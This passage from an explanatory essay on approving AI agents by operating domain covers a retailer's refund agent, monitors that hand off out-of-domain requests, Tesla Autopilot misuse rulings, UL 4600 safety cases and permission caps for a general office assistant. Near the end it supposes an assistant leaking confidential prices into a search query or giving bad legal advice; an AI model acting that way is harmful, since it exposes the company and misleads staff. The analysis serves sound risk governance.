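The refund agent is probably not in a high-risk category, though an agent that ranked job applicants for the same retailer probably would be. The retailer can still use the concepts, particularly foreseeable misuse, which means it must consider requests other than those it hoped to receive.

### A domain too narrow to be useful

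A company can make almost any agent look safe by shrinking its domain. The retailer could approve the refund agent only for unopened lamps that cost less than £10 and have already reached the warehouse. The claim about its failure rate might then be true, but the agent would be nearly useless.

Narrowing the domain can raise the total risk. Suppose the retailer excludes so many ordinary refunds that 60% of messages fall outside the domain instead of 2%, and its monitor performs as before. The monitor then sends about 5,400 cases a day to staff, who would need around 540 hours to handle them. Based on the figures in the approval statement, a handover may cause harm in 1 case in 1,000, while the agent would have caused harm in at most 1 in 10,000 of these ordinary refunds. The total rises from 2.2 to about 6.9 harmful outcomes per 10,000 requests, though the rate inside the domain is no worse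 than before.

The approval statement shows this because it gives the out-of-domain share and the fallback workload next to the in-domain risk. An approver who saw only the in-domain rate might think well of the proposal, but she would send it back if she also saw an out-of-domain share of 60% and a fallback workload of 540 hours.

A narrow domain can still be worthwhile if many people have the same simple need. Nolla hopes that handling routine acne will leave dermatologists more time for complicated patients and possible skin cancers. Whether that happens depends on how many patients the AI can treat, so the pilot's results should include how many it turned away.

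### Shifting the blame to users

A company might also publish a domain, let people freely operate outside it, and blame them when something goes wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, has criticized Tesla for this.

Tesla's Autopilot was an SAE Level 2 system, which steered and controlled the car's speed under a human driver's constant supervision. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In March 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot in Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver was killed. In its 2020 report, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla's driver for inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that the crash was caused in part by a design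 that let the driver disengage from driving and by Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was meant for. The board had recommended such limits to Tesla and other manufacturers in 2017, after a similar death in Williston, Florida. Tesla maintained that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where it is appropriate to use the system.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, had meanwhile opened its own investigation. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, though Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis. A software update added more prominent warnings, extra checks on the driver's attention and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. It did not confine the steering feature to controlled-access highways. In April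 2024, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for another fatal Autopilot crash from 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada and now sells its more advanced driver assistance instead, though older cars with Autopilot are still on the road.

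Tesla's argument has some force for a licensed driver who has read the manual and can see the road, but very little for a refund customer who has never seen the domain table and has no reason to know that it excludes product advice. The objection therefore counts against domains that exist only in a manual. If the refund tool refuses an order that is 34 days old, the customer can't misuse it that way. Where the retailer can't enforce a limit exactly, as with product advice, it should bear the losses from violations its monitor misses.

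Utah wrote a similar principle into its contract with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla gets relief from state rules only for the services in its written proposal, and every party must sign any amendment. The domain therefore restricts what Nolla may do but not what patients may claim. The office also says that companies should not benefit from escalating fewer cases. A retailer that rewards its returns manager for a low handover rate would create an incentive to escalate fewer.

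### Harm outside the domain

A customer who burns herself after following bad advice is hurt just as badly even if the retailer had classed her question as out-of-domain. If risk acceptance covered only in-domain harm, a company could ignore its worst outcomes by defining the domain to exclude them.

Safety engineers reject that reading of a domain. UL 4600, an American standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, requires developers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The safety case must cover normal operation, departures from the domain and foreseeable misuse. The AI Act's rule on foreseeable misuse leads to the same conclusion in law.

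The objection is right, and the approval statement has to answer it with numbers. Of the refund agent's 2.2 harmful outcomes per 10,000, about 1.2 come from messages outside the domain, either because the monitor missed them or because the handover went wrong. The approver accepts that risk too, even though she has not approved the agent to handle those messages. A company that confuses what it has approved with what it is responsible for will measure only the risk inside the domain.

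The evidence about requests the monitor misses will usually be worse than the evidence about in-domain requests. The retailer tested 30,000 in-domain requests but only 60 that the monitor had missed, and future customers may make requests unlike any of those 60. An approver could allow for this by assuming a higher rate of harm. If 1 in 5 missed requests led to harm, the total would rise to about 5.2 in 10,000, above her limit, and she would have to ask for a better monitor or a safer fallback before signing.

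### Agents with no single domain

The domain is hardest to define for a general-purpose agent. Suppose the retailer gives its 200 office employees an assistant that can search files, write documents, use a browser and buy things. They might ask it to compare suppliers or plan a farewell party. No table of tasks could cover everything they might ask for, and defining the domain as "office work" would exclude almost nothing.

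The retailer could approve the assistant task by task. Each approval would have its own tests and failure rate, like the refund agent's, but employees would have to wait for approval whenever they thought of a new use. Khoo and colleagues consider an in-depth assessment of every agentic system unsustainable in the long run, and assessing every task would take even more work.

Alternatively, it could approve the assistant based on its permissions and their possible consequences. The assistant might read internal files that the employee can already open, draft messages without sending them, and spend up to £50 per employee per day. Even if every purchase were wrong, the loss could not exceed £10,000 a day. Provided that software enforces the caps, this claim requires no operational profile or failure rate, so it holds even for tasks nobody has thought of.

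The pharmaceutical company MSD uses a related method for its 75,000 employees. According to IMDA, it sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on what they may do, what data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top need technical enforcement while they run. Agents built into other companies' software are by default allowed to act only within that software.

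A cap works for money but not for every kind of harm. The assistant could give an employee bad legal advice using only its permissions to read and draft, and the damage has no obvious maximum. It could also combine permissions in a harmful way, for example by putting confidential prices into a search query. If the worst case is unacceptable, as it would be for an agent that can delete the order database, knowing it helps the approver only if she also has evidence that it is rare. That evidence has to come from tests of particular tasks.

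Permissions are therefore a reasonable basis for approving work that is easy to undo and whose possible losses are capped. Any action that pays customers, sends messages outside the company or deletes records needs approval as a task, with a measured failure rate. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow rules over a single "all-powerful" one, which makes this division easier to enforce.

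So the objection succeeds against a domain defined as a list of tasks, but the general assistant still has a domain defined by its users, data, permissions and caps. The assistant has no payment tool, so it can't refund a customer when an employee asks. It can pass the request to the refund agent, but that agent's approval covers only signed-in customers, so the retailer would first have to add employees to that approval as a new group of users.
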